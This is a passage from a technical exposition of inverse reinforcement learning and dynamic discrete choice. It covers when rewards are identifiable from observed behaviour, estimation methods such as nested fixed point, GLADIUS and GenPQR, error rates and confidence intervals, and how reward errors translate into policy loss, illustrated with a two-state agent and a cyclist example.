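Suppose the two-state agent's true rewards for staying and switching are 0.277 and −0.609 in state 1, and −0.693 and −1.193 in state 2. From the agent's choices in the original environment, the observer can infer only that the reward for staying exceeds the reward for switching by 1.386 − 0.5D in state 1 and by 0.5D in state 2, where D is the unknown gap V(1) − V(2).

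He then watches the agent in the environment where a coin toss decides the next state, so only immediate rewards affect its choices. In state 2, the agent chooses to stay 62 percent of the time. The log-odds are 0.5, so D is 1, which determines every reward up to one constant added to all of them. He can check this result in state 1, where the agent should choose to stay 71 percent of the time. Any other figure would mean that no single reward explains both records.

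### Two environments with one reward

Cao and colleagues generalise this in their second theorem. Take two agents, or one agent at two times, with the same reward and the same known τ but different transition probabilities or discount factors. Each policy gives a formula for the reward in terms of the unknown state values, and the two formulas must agree:

τ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s')|s,a] = τ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s')|s,a].

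There is one such equation for each action in each state, so the observer has |S||A| linear equations in 2|S| unknowns. Any two solutions differ by functions w₁ and w₂ for which

w₁(s) − γ₁E₁[w₁(s')|s,a] = w₂(s) − γ₂E₂[w₂(s')|s,a] in every state and for every action.

Suitable constants always satisfy this. Cao and colleagues call the pair of problems *value-distinguishing* if every solution has at least one constant function, which forces the other to be constant too. The theorem says that for such a pair, either no reward explains both policies or the reward is identified up to an added constant. The left side of the last equation is a potential term in one environment and the right side is a potential term in the other. So the condition means that only a constant can be added to the reward without changing behaviour in either environment. (If τ is unknown, the scale stays free as well.)

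The cyclist's two chains are value-distinguishing. With the old chain she services a smooth bicycle on 17.5 percent of Mondays, and with the better chain on 13.4 percent. Servicing a smooth bicycle gives her a smooth one next week with either chain, so the equation for that action reduces to

log 0.175 + 0.1v₁(smooth) = log 0.134 + 0.1v₂(smooth).

The better chain has therefore raised the value of a smooth bicycle by 10 × log(0.175/0.134), or about 2.7. The remaining equations show that a smooth bicycle was worth 1 more than a worn one under the old chain, so the neighbour can recover all her rewards up to a constant without guessing which action earns the same in both states.

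The method depends on the reward staying the same. If the better chain is also quieter, so she enjoys riding more, the equations will usually have no exact solution, but with few actions there are few spare equations for detecting the problem. Two people with different discount factors may well differ in their tastes too.

### How many environments, and how different?

The definition of a value-distinguishing pair is hard to check directly, but Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn it into a rank condition in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The coefficients of the linear equations form a matrix with |S||A| rows and 2|S| columns, and the reward is identified up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. With three experts, the required rank is 3|S| − 1. The check requires only the transition probabilities and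 discount factors, so an analyst can run it before observing any choices.

If only the discount factor differs, the condition is simpler. The differences between one action's transition matrix and each of the others, stacked into a single matrix, must have rank |S| − 1, so the actions must lead to sufficiently varied next states. The two-state environment meets this condition, but the coin-toss version doesn't, because all its actions give the same next-state probabilities and the discount factor therefore has no effect on the choices.

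Rolland and colleagues tested the condition in simulations. The firm in the table decides how much to invest, and its state is a combination of one of 20 capital levels and one of 20 productivity levels.

| Environment | States | What differed between two experts | Rank needed | Rank found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random transitions, 5 actions | 18 | Transitions | 35 | 35 in all 100 runs |
| Grid, 4 directions | 100 | Noise in movement, 0.2 or 0.4 | 199 | 199 |
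| Investing firm | 400 | Volatility of productivity, 0.02 or 0.04 | 799 | 552 |

On the grid, changing only the discount factor also worked. For the firm, no number of experts can identify the reward, because the firm's productivity changes regardless of what the firm does. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identified if the state includes such an *exogenous variable*, even if the variable behaves differently in each environment.

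For example, suppose the cyclist's reward is 5 lower in every rainy week, whether she rides or takes the bus. She can't affect the rain, so the loss never changes what she does, and watching her in a wetter city would not reveal it. Her choices can still show whether rain makes riding worse relative to servicing. Many economic problems include prices, demand or weather, so this result rules out full identification in a lot of cases where people would want it.

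### When two environments are nearly the same

Cao and colleagues warn that, even when the rank test is passed, nearly singular equations turn small errors in the estimated policies and transition probabilities into large errors in the reward. They measure how close the equations are to singular by the ratio of the matrix's largest singular value to its second smallest (the smallest is always zero, because of the constants).

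The two-state problem shows how bad it can get. Suppose a second agent has the same rewards as the first, whose discount factor is 0.5, but its own discount factor is γ₂. Solving the equations gives

V(1) − V(2) = ((1 − γ₂)A − γ₂B)/(γ₂ − 0.5).

Here V is the first agent's state value. A is how much higher the second agent's log-odds of staying in state 1 are than the first agent's, and B is how much lower the second agent's log(π(stay|1)/π(stay|2)) is than the first agent's.

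If the second agent ignores the future, the division doubles any error in the numerator. If its discount factor is 0.51 instead, the division multiplies the error by 100. That agent chooses to stay 80.2 percent of the time when in state 1 and 49.7 percent when in state 2, almost exactly as the first agent does. An observer who recorded 50.0 percent instead of 49.7 would estimate the gap as 0.70 instead of 1.

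Errors in the transition probabilities can also make an unidentified reward look identified, because a small change in a matrix can raise its rank. Rolland and colleagues show that if each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one in spectral norm, the true test matrix passes the rank test whenever the second smallest singular value of the estimated test matrix exceeds ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount factor. With four actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the threshold is about 0.025.

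An experimenter who can choose the second environment should therefore make it very different from the first. The coin toss works well because it removes the future from the comparison. In 2016, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh studied how to choose environments for experts who always take the best action. Cao and colleagues report that, in suitably chosen environments, such experts' choices reveal a state-only reward up to a constant and a scale.

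### Predicting behaviour in a third environment

An observer who only wants to forecast choices in one new environment may not need the whole reward. Rolland and colleagues give another rank condition for when every reward that fits two experts gives the same policy in a third environment. This condition holds exactly when observing a third expert there would not narrow down the reward any further.

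The investing firm meets this condition. Observing it at volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04 does not identify its reward, but all the rewards that fit those observations predict the same behaviour at a volatility of 0.6. In a second example, wind pushes an agent around a grid with 400 states. After observing four experts under different wind patterns, Rolland and colleagues could train an optimal agent for other wind patterns, though the reward remained unidentified. They conjecture that the number of experts needed is linked to the number of wind directions.

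These forecasts work because the unidentified part of the reward doesn't matter in the new environment. A guarantee for every small change is much more demanding. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider agents that must also obey safety limits. They prove that a recovered reward is guaranteed to give the right behaviour under all nearby transition probabilities and any setting of the limits only if it equals the true reward up to a constant.

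Safety limits can hide part of the reward. In one example, an agent makes a one-off choice between two actions with rewards of 0 and 2, but may take the better action at most 75 percent of the time. Without the limit, the agent would take that action 88 percent of the time. An observer who didn't know about the limit would infer a reward gap of log 3, or 1.10, and would predict that the agent would still choose the better action 75 percent of the time if the limit were removed. Knowing about the limit, an observer could conclude only that the gap is at least 1.10.

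### An agent with a deadline

A single environment can provide the necessary variation if the decision problem has a last period and the reward stays the same throughout. If nothing of value follows the last period, the agent considers only the immediate reward when making its final decision. When making the decision before that, it also considers the reward it can expect in the last period.

If the two-state agent has a deadline, it stays in state 1 71 percent of the time at its last decision, 79 percent at the one before, and 80 percent long before the end. Its choices at the last decision reveal the differences in immediate reward between actions within each state. The log-odds of staying in state 1 differ by 0.42 between the last two decisions, which is the discount factor of 0.5 times the gap between the two states' last-period values. That gap is therefore 0.84, which fixes how the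 rewards in one state compare with those in the other.

Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study when the reward can be identified if actions have deterministic results. If the agent can get from any state and action to any other, a long enough horizon identifies the reward up to a constant exactly when the lengths of all possible round trips have no common divisor above 1. One state where the agent can stay put is enough, so they advise neuroscientists studying what a mouse wants in a maze to let it stand still.

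If the lengths of all round trips share a common divisor greater than one, the agent visits groups of states in a fixed rotation, and its behaviour does not identify the reward. Cao and colleagues point out that one could add c to the rewards in one group and subtract c/γ from those in the next. The two changes cancel over each round, so behaviour stays the same.

Kim and colleagues did not settle the case of random transitions, but they showed that such transitions can prevent identification. If every action leads to every state with equal probability, an agent whose reward is 10 higher in one state than in the others, whatever action it takes there, behaves exactly like an agent with a constant reward. Cao and colleagues later extended the positive result to random transitions and any known final reward. The reward can be identified, for example, if the transitions satisfy a similar round-trip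 condition and each state offers as many independent actions as it has possible next states.

The observer must estimate a separate policy for each number of periods remaining, so he needs records of many agents reaching the deadline rather than one long record. The reward must also stay constant as the deadline approaches. A student who works harder before an exam may be responding to the deadline, or his enjoyment of revision may have changed.

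### Rewards that depend only on the state

Suppose the agent cares where it is but not what it does there. Two actions in the same state then have the same immediate reward, so any preference between them must come from what follows:

τ log(π(a|s)/π(a₀|s)) = γ(E[V(s')|s,a] − E[V(s')|s,a₀]).

These equations contain only the state values as unknowns. Cao and colleagues prove that they determine the reward up to a constant if a solution exists and the transitions are varied enough. The transitions are varied enough exactly when only constant functions have the same average next-period value for every action in each state. The same condition applies to identification from two known discount factors. A second agent who ignored the future would reveal the reward differences between actions, which the state-only assumption sets to zero.

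Unlike a reference action, this assumption can conflict with the observed choices. The two-state agent's choices in state 1 would require V(1) − V(2) to be 2.77, but its choices in state 2 would require the same difference to be zero, so no state-only reward explains both. If the agent stayed 20 percent of the time in state 2 instead of 50, the choices in both states would give a difference of 2.77.

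The adversarial method of Fu's group, which trained the disabled ant, relies on this assumption. In the version designed to transfer, the classifier's score is g(s) + γh(s') − h(s), where g is meant to recover the reward and h the state value. Kang shows that g equals the true reward, up to a constant, under four conditions, and that the result can fail if any one of them is dropped.

The true reward and the learned g must both depend on the state alone, because otherwise potentials can move freely between g and h. Training must also reach its exact end point, where the classifier can't distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's. If it stops earlier, the score partly reflects the learner's current policy.

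If two actions in one state lead to states x and y, comparing their scores fixes h(x) − h(y). A chain of such comparisons must also connect all the states, and every state must be reachable from some state. If the states split into separate groups, h can shift by a different constant in each group.

Finally, transitions must be deterministic. The score has to match log π(a|s), but it depends on which next state occurs and log π(a|s) doesn't. Some later versions of the method replace h(s') with its average over next states. Kang points out that this removes the mismatch but does not guarantee identification. Suppose one action always leads to state B and another leads to A or C with equal probability. Values of 1, 2 and 3 for A, B and C give both actions an average of 2, and so do values of 2, 2 and 2. If these are the only actions, the choices can't distinguish the two sets of values.

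Real environments are rarely deterministic, and people usually care about what they do as well as where they end up. The cyclist's repair bill, for example, is a cost of an action. I would therefore treat a reward from this method as identified only in problems built to meet its conditions, such as simulated mazes.

### Rewards built from known features

Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features also reduces the number of unknowns. Suppose the two-state agent gains w₁ in each period that it starts in state 1 and loses w₂ whenever it switches. Its log-odds of staying are then w₂ + 0.5D in state 1 and w₂ − 0.5D in state 2. These equal 1.386 and 0, so w₂ is 0.693 and D is 1.386, and the formula for the reward gives w₁ = 1.163. The reward is no longer free up to an additive constant, because a weighted sum of these two features is the same for every state and action only when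 it is zero.

The weights are unique because choices determine the reward up to an added potential, and no change in these two weights amounts to adding one. With features, two experts also identify the investing firm's reward exactly, despite the exogenous productivity. Rolland and colleagues wrote this reward in terms of sales, remaining capital and investment, and the enlarged system had rank 803, the number needed to recover 800 state values and three weights.

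The result depends on choosing the right features. The two-state calculation assumes that switching reduces the reward by the same amount in both states. Because it estimates two weights from two observed probabilities, it would fit almost any behaviour perfectly, even if that assumption were false. With fewer features than free probabilities, the data can reject some incorrect feature lists.

### Finding the discount factor

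Everything so far takes the discount factor as given. According to *Joint Analysis of the Discount Factor and Payoff Parameters* (Komarova, Sanches and colleagues, 2018), most empirical studies assume its value without formal justification. One reason, as we saw, is that choices alone cannot identify it. Another is that it enters the equations nonlinearly, which makes it harder to study than the reward weights.

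Observing people with different discount factors doesn't avoid the problem, because the linear equations contain both γ₁ and γ₂. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies experts who share a reward but have unknown discount factors. More rewards fit the choices in this case than when the discount factors are known. The paper's two algorithms learn a shared reward and a discount factor for each expert that together reproduce the observed policies.

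To identify the discount factor, economists often look for something that changes the future but not present rewards. Suppose the bicycle shop announces that servicing will cost more from next month. This Monday's rewards are the same, so if the cyclist becomes more likely to service her bicycle now, she must be looking ahead. Economists call the assumption that present rewards are unaffected an *exclusion restriction*.

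Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord show in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) that each such restriction gives an equation whose only unknown is the discount factor γ. Once the analyst sets the reference action's reward to zero, choice probabilities and transitions determine the state values for any given γ, so one can compute the response each γ implies. The equation can have several solutions, but only finitely many. For example, if acting now brings a gain of 1 next period and a loss of 1 the period after, these future payoffs are worth γ − γ² today, so an observed response of 0.21 fits both γ = 0.3 and γ = 0.7. A second restriction may show which is right.

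People may also give extra weight to the present. The analyst must then identify both an ordinary discount factor δ and a further factor β that applies to everything after today. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses two exclusion restrictions, in different periods, to obtain two equations for δ and β.

Komarova and colleagues instead use the form of the reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the equations are linear in the weights for any fixed γ. An analyst can try each γ between 0 and 1, find the best weights by least squares, and plot the remaining error. The discount factor is identified if only one value of γ brings the error to zero, but not if the plot has a flat stretch at the bottom. The answer does not depend on which cost the analyst sets to zero. Komarova and colleagues applied the method to American cement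 producers and estimated the discount factor with what they describe as reasonable precision, along with a fixed operating cost and 25 costs of changing capacity.

Some combinations of costs can be identified without a discount factor or a normalisation. Komarova and colleagues compare firms that take the same action today but took different actions last period. If last period's action affects today's reward but not what follows today's action, the firms' expected future rewards cancel. In the simulated market of the previous section, this comparison identifies the entry cost minus the scrap value minus the fixed cost (an entrant there pays no fixed cost in its first period). This combination equals −6.5 in the true model and in both normalised versions.

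## How is the reward estimated from a finite record, and how large is the error?

The formulas so far take the agent's choice probabilities as exact. A real record gives only frequencies, and their errors pass into the reward. Suppose an observer sees the two-state agent 1,000 times in each state and sets the reward for staying to zero. The reward for switching in state 1 is then

r(1,switch) = log π(switch|1) − 2 log π(stay|1) + log π(stay|2),

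or −1.856 at the true probabilities. The observed frequency of staying will typically miss by about 0.013 in state 1 and 0.016 in state 2, which gives the reward a standard error of 0.10. A hundred times as many visits would reduce that to 0.01.

The factor of 2 in the formula is 1/(1 − γ) at γ = 0.5. If an agent always stays in state 1, the same log-probability enters the sum every period, and so does any error in it. At γ = 0.95 the factor is 20, and the same frequencies give an estimated reward of −10.3 with a standard error of 0.71.

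### Actions that the agent rarely takes

The log-odds of an action with probability p, estimated from n visits to a state, have a standard error of about 1/√(np(1 − p)). With 1,000 visits, the standard error is 0.06 for an action the agent takes half the time and 0.32 for one it takes 1 percent of the time. The observer expects to see the rare action ten times but could easily see it seven or thirteen times.

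Taking logarithms also introduces a bias. Frequencies of 0.5 and 1.5 percent average to 1 percent, but their logarithms average 0.14 less than the logarithm of 1 percent, so the estimated rewards of rare actions tend to be too low.

The number of visits needed for a given standard error grows quickly with the gap between action values. If one of two actions is worth H more than the other (with τ = 1), the agent takes the worse one with probability 1/(1 + e^H), which is roughly e^(−H) when H is large. Estimating H with a standard error of 0.1 therefore takes about 500 visits for a gap of 1, 15,000 for a gap of 5 and 2.2 million for a gap of 10.

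An action that never appears in the record has an estimated log-probability of minus infinity. Analysts often replace very small probabilities with a fixed minimum, but then the minimum determines the estimate. A minimum of 0.001 gives a log-probability of −6.9, and a minimum of 0.0001 gives −9.2.

### Solving the problem for every trial reward

Rust's 1987 method, the *nested fixed point*, avoids taking logarithms of raw frequencies. The analyst estimates the transition probabilities from the record and writes the reward as a formula with a few unknown parameters. For each trial set of parameters, a computer solves the soft Bellman equation and calculates how likely the recorded choices are under the resulting policy. An outer search adjusts the parameters to make those choices as likely as possible.

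Suppose the neighbour knows the cyclist's rewards for riding, 1 and 0, and wants to estimate her cost of servicing. A trial cost of 0 implies that she services a worn bicycle on 65 percent of Mondays, and a trial cost of 2 implies 31 percent. If she does so on about 47 percent, the search will settle on a cost near 1.

When the reward is a formula with few parameters, data from common situations can help estimate the reward in rare ones. Rust, for example, used a straight line to infer the costs of nearly new engines from those of old ones. If the formula is wrong, more data will not correct the resulting error.

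The method also takes a lot of computation, because it must solve the decision problem again for each trial reward. Ten state variables with 20 possible values each give about 10 trillion states. The outer search over rewards can also miss the best fit. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that when transitions are random, the likelihood need not have the shape that guarantees a simple search will find it.

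### Estimating the choices first

Hotz and Miller's two-step method first estimates the choice and transition probabilities. The log-odds give the differences between action values, and the future values come either from solving the linear equation for V or from simulating what happens after each action. The method then finds the reward that matches these quantities.

Some problems don't even need the simulation. After an engine replacement, the old mileage no longer matters. If replacement also earns the same at every mileage x, the values beyond next month cancel, leaving (with τ = 1)

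r(x,keep) − r(x,replace) = log(π(keep|x)/π(replace|x)) + γE[log π(replace|x')|keep] − γE[log π(replace|x')|replace].

The right-hand side contains only this month's and next month's choice probabilities, a property economists call *finite dependence*. This makes the calculation easy, but every term contains the logarithm of a replacement probability. An analyst would have to smooth that probability at the low mileages where Rust's record has no replacements.

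Kang and colleagues point out that the two-step route still requires estimating the transition probabilities, which becomes impractical when the state has many variables. Their method and the regression method described after it work directly from recorded transitions.

### One next state in place of an average

Kang and colleagues estimate action values that make the recorded choices likely and satisfy the soft Bellman equation for the reference action, whose reward the analyst knows. Fitting the choices determines the differences between action values within each state, and the Bellman equation determines their levels.

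The obvious way to impose the second requirement is to penalise the squared gap between the two sides of the equation. But the equation contains the average value of the next state, and each recorded transition shows only one next state. Substituting that one value changes the penalty. Kang proves that

average squared gap with one next state = true squared gap + γ² × variance of V(s').

The extra term is the variance of γV(s'). It doesn't shrink as the record grows, because it describes how random the environment is.

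If the cyclist rides a smooth bicycle, it will be worth 7.43 or 6.43 next Monday with equal probability. The variance is therefore 0.25, and the extra term is 0.81 × 0.25, or about 0.20. This term is present even when the action values are correct. An estimator can reduce it by giving the two states values that are closer together than the true ones.

The distortion can be large even with unlimited data. Suppose the neighbour again knows the rewards for riding, uses riding as the reference action and fits the cyclist's choices exactly. If he minimises the uncorrected penalty, he will estimate that a smooth bicycle is worth only 0.35 more than a worn one, instead of 1. He would then conclude that servicing a worn bicycle lowers her reward by 0.18, instead of 1.

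In such a small problem he could average over the many Mondays when she rode a smooth bicycle, but with continuous states the same state may never occur twice. Choosing a reference action whose outcome is certain, such as servicing, removes the extra term.

Kang and colleagues correct the penalty with a second function, ζ(s,a), which predicts the value of the next state. They subtract γ²(V(s') − ζ(s,a))² from each squared gap. For the ride on a smooth bicycle, ζ is 6.93 and both possible next-state values are 0.5 away from it, so the subtraction removes 0.20.

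The GLADIUS algorithm alternates between improving ζ and Q, usually with a neural network for each. It then estimates the reward as Q(s,a) − γζ(s,a), so the analyst doesn't need a model of the transitions.

The correction depends on ζ averaging over similar states. If every state in the record is different and ζ is flexible enough to reproduce each next value exactly, the correction is zero and the bias returns.

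GLADIUS was tested on a simulated version of Rust's problem. Each bus had 20 possible mileages and was observed for 100 periods. Upkeep cost 1 per unit of mileage, and replacing the engine cost 5. The table gives the average percentage error in the recovered rewards.

| Buses | Nested fixed point | GLADIUS | SAmQ | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.62 | 3.44 | 4.92 | 80.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 1.55 | 72.17 |
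| 5,000 | 0.40 | 0.12 | no result | 46.45 |

The nested fixed point method used the true transition probabilities and the correct linear form of the reward. SAmQ groups similar states, and its code ran out of memory on the largest records. Behavioural cloning fits only the choices, so it does not determine the level of the action values. IQ-Learn, a popular imitation method, also does not enforce the Bellman equation, and its error was about 113 percent at nearly every sample size.

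Surprisingly, GLADIUS beat a method with more correct information, partly because the score weights each mileage by how often it occurs. In the detailed results for 1,000 buses, 71 percent of the decisions to keep an engine came at the lowest mileage, where GLADIUS was almost exact and the nested fixed point was 1.2 percent off. At mileage 10, which never occurred in those data, the nested fixed point was still 1.2 percent off and GLADIUS was 6.4 percent off. The nested fixed point's straight line would have been better for predictions about old engines, provided that costs really follow a straight line.

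GLADIUS has a clearer advantage when the state is large. Kang and colleagues added irrelevant variables without marking them as such. With 1,000 buses, GLADIUS's error was 1.24 percent with two extra variables and 11.35 percent with 100. Methods that have to list the states could not run on the larger versions.

### One classification and a few regressions

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* splits reward estimation into standard prediction tasks. Its method, GenPQR, first trains a classifier to predict the action from the state, which gives an estimate of log π(a|s). The analyst also sets the normalisation described earlier by choosing a reference policy ν and its average reward g(s).

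GenPQR then runs a series of regressions. Starting from Q = 0, it computes for each recorded transition

log π(a|s) − g(s) + γ Σ ν(a'|s')Q(s',a'), with the sum over next actions,

and fits a new Q that predicts this number from s and a. It repeats the step with the new Q until the answers settle, then subtracts each state's average and adds g(s), as before.

Each regression also uses only one next state per transition, but this doesn't cause the bias described above. The target contains the previous Q, which stays fixed during the regression, so the randomness of the next state adds the same amount to the squared error for every candidate Q.

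Repeated regression adds an error in each round if the chosen type of function can't represent the next target well. Kang and colleagues cite a warning that such methods can diverge even with unlimited data.

In simulations, GenPQR's advantage over Deep PQR was largest when the reference action was rare. With 200 recorded trajectories and 311 uses of the reference action, the mean squared error was 2.60 for Deep PQR and 0.91 for GenPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and 6,280 uses, the errors were 0.70 and 0.60. When the number of actions rose to 40, Deep PQR's error exceeded 4 and GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

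Another experiment took g(s) from a separate data set of trajectories that recorded outcomes but not actions. With 20 possible actions and 5,000 of these extra trajectories, the error was 0.210, compared with 0.443 when GenPQR used a reference action instead. With 100 extra trajectories, there was no clear difference. All these simulations had deterministic transitions, so they do not test how well the regressions work when next states are random.

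All four methods take γ as given and fix τ at 1. They differ in what else the analyst has to supply.

| Method | Reward | Transition probabilities | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested fixed point | A formula with few parameters | Estimated first | Solving the problem for every trial |
| Two-step route | Usually a formula | Estimated first | Logs of rare frequencies |
| GLADIUS | Known for one action per state | Not needed | Predicting the next state's value well |
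| GenPQR | Average known under a reference policy | Not needed | Rare actions and repeated regression error |

### How fast the error falls

If an error falls as 1/√N, where N is the number of recorded transitions, its square falls as 1/N, and papers quote both. Kang and colleagues prove that one part of the error in GLADIUS's action values falls as 1/√N. Another part, from stopping the computation early, falls as one over the fourth root of the number of steps, so halving it takes 16 times as many steps.

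The proof for GLADIUS assumes that the network has at least as many parameters as there are state–action pairs at which it is evaluated. The network in the experiments had two hidden layers of ten units, which is far too small to meet this condition in the tests with many irrelevant variables. The theorem therefore does not explain GLADIUS's encouraging results in those tests.

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, from December 2025, normalises the reward without a reference action. Among all the rewards that fit the choices, it estimates the one with the smallest mean square, with each state-action pair weighted by how often it occurs. For the two-state agent, this reward is 0.366 for staying and −0.902 for switching in state 1, and −0.222 for staying and −0.340 for switching in state 2.

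Choosing the smallest reward has a statistical advantage because it is an orthogonal projection, like dropping a perpendicular from a point to a plane, and a projection never makes an error larger. The factor 1/(1 − γ) disappears from the error bound if the transition probabilities and visit frequencies are known exactly, but it reappears in the bound for the practical version of the method, which has to approximate the transitions.

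How fast the error falls depends on how complicated the policy is. If a fixed number of parameters can describe the policy, the squared error falls as 1/N, apart from logarithmic factors, where N is the number of observations. Successive states in one record are correlated, so the effective sample size is N divided by the number of steps it takes for the agent's state to become nearly independent of its starting state.

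If the observer assumes only that the action values are smooth functions of d state variables, the squared error falls as N^(−2m/(2m+d)), where m measures the smoothness. With m = 2, halving the error takes about 6 times as much data for one variable and 128 times as much for ten. The paper also proves a lower bound with the same exponent, so no estimator can achieve a faster rate under these assumptions.

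The paper's general error bound grows only logarithmically as the smallest action probability shrinks, and therefore roughly in proportion to the value gap H. GenPQR's bound contains one over the square root of that probability, which grows like e^(H/2). Both bounds weight errors by how often the agent takes each action. With n observations, the estimated log-probability of an action with probability p has a squared error of about 1/(np), and weighting by p reduces this to about 1/n. GenPQR's exponential factor therefore partly reflects a cruder step in its proof. However, the error in the reward of one particular rare action does grow exponentially with H, and a small weighted average can hide it.

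In May 2026, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour studied rewards that are weighted sums of d known features in problems with a finite number of periods. They prove that the squared error in the weights falls as 1/n, where n is the number of recorded trajectories. Earlier guarantees for this kind of method showed only that its excess loss falls as 1/√n. Their 1/n result uses an error measure that gives less importance to errors that hardly affect behaviour, so the separate weights of two features that almost always rise together may still be far off.

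The estimator chooses the weights that minimise the gap between the best attainable total reward and the agent's recorded total, counting the entropy bonus. The search for these weights is always well behaved, which is not guaranteed when maximising the likelihood. If transitions are deterministic, the two criteria coincide on any record, and the 1/n rate is the best possible, up to logarithmic factors, when the model is correct.

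When transitions are random, luck can affect the estimate. If the cyclist's smooth bicycle happens to stay smooth in 60 percent of the weeks she rides it, rather than the expected half, the criterion attributes some of the extra smooth weeks to her preferences. The likelihood avoids this error because it depends only on what she chose in each state. It is an open question whether any method can combine the likelihood's accuracy with a reliable search.

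### Confidence intervals

A convergence rate does not give the likely error of a particular estimate. Rust's method provides standard errors, but these can be misleading if the formula for the reward is wrong. Flexible learners such as neural networks do not need such a formula, but they usually smooth their estimates, and the resulting bias can be larger than the sampling error.

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* corrects this bias for one chosen quantity at a time, such as the difference in value between two policies. Suppose the quantity is log π(stay|1), whose true value is −0.223. A network that smooths across states estimates the probability of staying as 0.7 instead of 0.8, which gives −0.357. In the record, the agent stays with frequency 0.8, which is 0.1 higher than the network's estimate. Dividing this difference by 0.7 gives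 a correction of 0.143, which moves the estimate to −0.214 and reduces the error from 0.134 to 0.009.

For a more complicated quantity, the correction compares each recorded choice with its predicted probability and weights the difference by how much that choice affects the quantity. A similar term compares recorded next states with predicted ones. The analyst must also estimate these weights.

After the correction, only products and squares of the estimation errors remain. If each error falls faster than N^(−1/4), these remainders become negligible compared with the ordinary sampling error, which falls as N^(−1/2). In large samples, the interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate then covers the true value about 95 percent of the time. The method also applies to parameters such as Rust's replacement cost, which it treats as part of the best linear approximation to the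 reward, so the interval is still meaningful if true costs are not linear.

The guarantee requires the logit model to be correct, γ to be known and every action to have at least some minimum probability in every state. It also requires many independent trajectories. Records from a large bus fleet might meet this last requirement, but one long record of a single cyclist would not.

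## How does an error in the reward become an error in the policy?

The neighbour might give his estimated reward to a machine that makes the cyclist's decisions for her. The machine can do its job with a wrong reward if that reward still leads to a good policy. A small error can make the machine do the opposite of what it should, even though some very large errors do no harm.

### The basic bound

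Suppose the true reward and the estimate differ by at most ε in every state and for every action. Any fixed policy then earns at most ε more or less per period under one than under the other, so its two discounted totals differ by at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).

The machine follows the policy that is best under the estimate. That policy's estimated total may be too high by ε/(1 − γ), and the estimated total of the truly best policy may be too low by the same amount. Since the machine's policy has the higher estimated total, its true total can fall short of the best one by at most

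2ε/(1 − γ).

With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.95 this is 4, as much as losing 0.2 in every period for ever.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) extends the same argument to errors in the transition probabilities. In the example, reward errors alone make the total reward of a fixed policy wrong by at most 2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the estimated transitions also put one percentage point of probability on the wrong next states, the error can reach 4.87. An older formula gives 5.8 because it counts the same misplaced probability more than once.

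The cyclist's problem shows that the bound on the policy's loss can be exact. Her rewards are 1 for riding a smooth bicycle, 0 for riding a worn one and −1 for servicing, with γ = 0.9. Servicing a worn bicycle yields a discounted total of 2.41 and riding it for ever yields 0, so a machine that maximises this total services it. If every estimated reward is within 0.12 of the truth, the machine still services the bicycle and loses nothing. If the errors reach 0.121 and all favour riding the worn bicycle, the machine rides it for ever and loses 2.41, compared with a bound of 2.42.

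### How far the choice probabilities move

A reward error also has a bounded effect on a logit agent's choice probabilities. Kang proves that the log-sum changes by no more than the largest change in any action value. Let D be the largest difference between the action values under the two rewards. The soft Bellman equation then gives D ≤ ε + γD, so D is at most ε/(1 − γ). The state values therefore also differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). At τ = 1, log π is the action value minus the state value, so it changes by at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

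In the example, that is again 4, but now on a logarithmic scale. So an action's probability could change by a factor of up to 55, and an even choice between two actions could become 98 to 2.

A logit agent loses little from small errors because its behaviour changes gradually. Suppose two actions in a one-off choice are equally good, but the estimated reward is 0.2 higher for one of them. The agent loses about 0.005 by acting on that estimate, counting the entropy bonus. Halving the error to 0.1 cuts the loss to a quarter. The noiseless machine, by contrast, lost nothing until its errors passed a threshold, and then lost 2.41 at once.

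### Large errors that cost nothing

The bound is for errors in the worst possible direction. As we saw, an error of the form c(s) − γE[c(s')|s,a] leaves the best policy unchanged, however large c is. For example, the two-state agent's reward with v(1) = 4 differs from log π by up to 4 for a single action. With γ = 0.5, the bound allows a loss of 16, but the actual loss is zero.

In a one-off choice, such an error is a term c(s) that is the same for every action. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. Suppose people rate several answers to each of many questions, and give lower marks to every answer when the question is hard. The question's difficulty doesn't change which answer is best. Lee and colleagues therefore subtract the average reward for each question before measuring the error, and derive a bound on the policy's loss from what remains.

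They also compare fitting the ratings themselves with fitting the differences between ratings of answers to the same question. Taking differences cancels the effect of difficulty. When the analyst chooses from a finite list of reward functions, the guarantee for differences has no error term for failing to model difficulty. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, neither method is always better, because two answers to one question may have very similar features, which makes the weights harder to estimate from differences.

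### A distance that ignores harmless differences

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) explains why Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, is a misleading way to compare two rewards. Multiplying a reward by a million moves it very far without changing how it ranks policies, whereas a tiny reward and its negative are very close but rank all policies in opposite orders.

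Their alternative, *standardised reward comparison* or STARC, has three steps. The analyst first replaces each reward with a standard member of its family of equivalent rewards, then divides by the reward's size to remove the scale, and only then measures the distance. For the first step, the analyst can choose any policy ν, compute its state values V^ν under the reward, and take

r(s,a) − V^ν(s) + γE[V^ν(s')|s,a].

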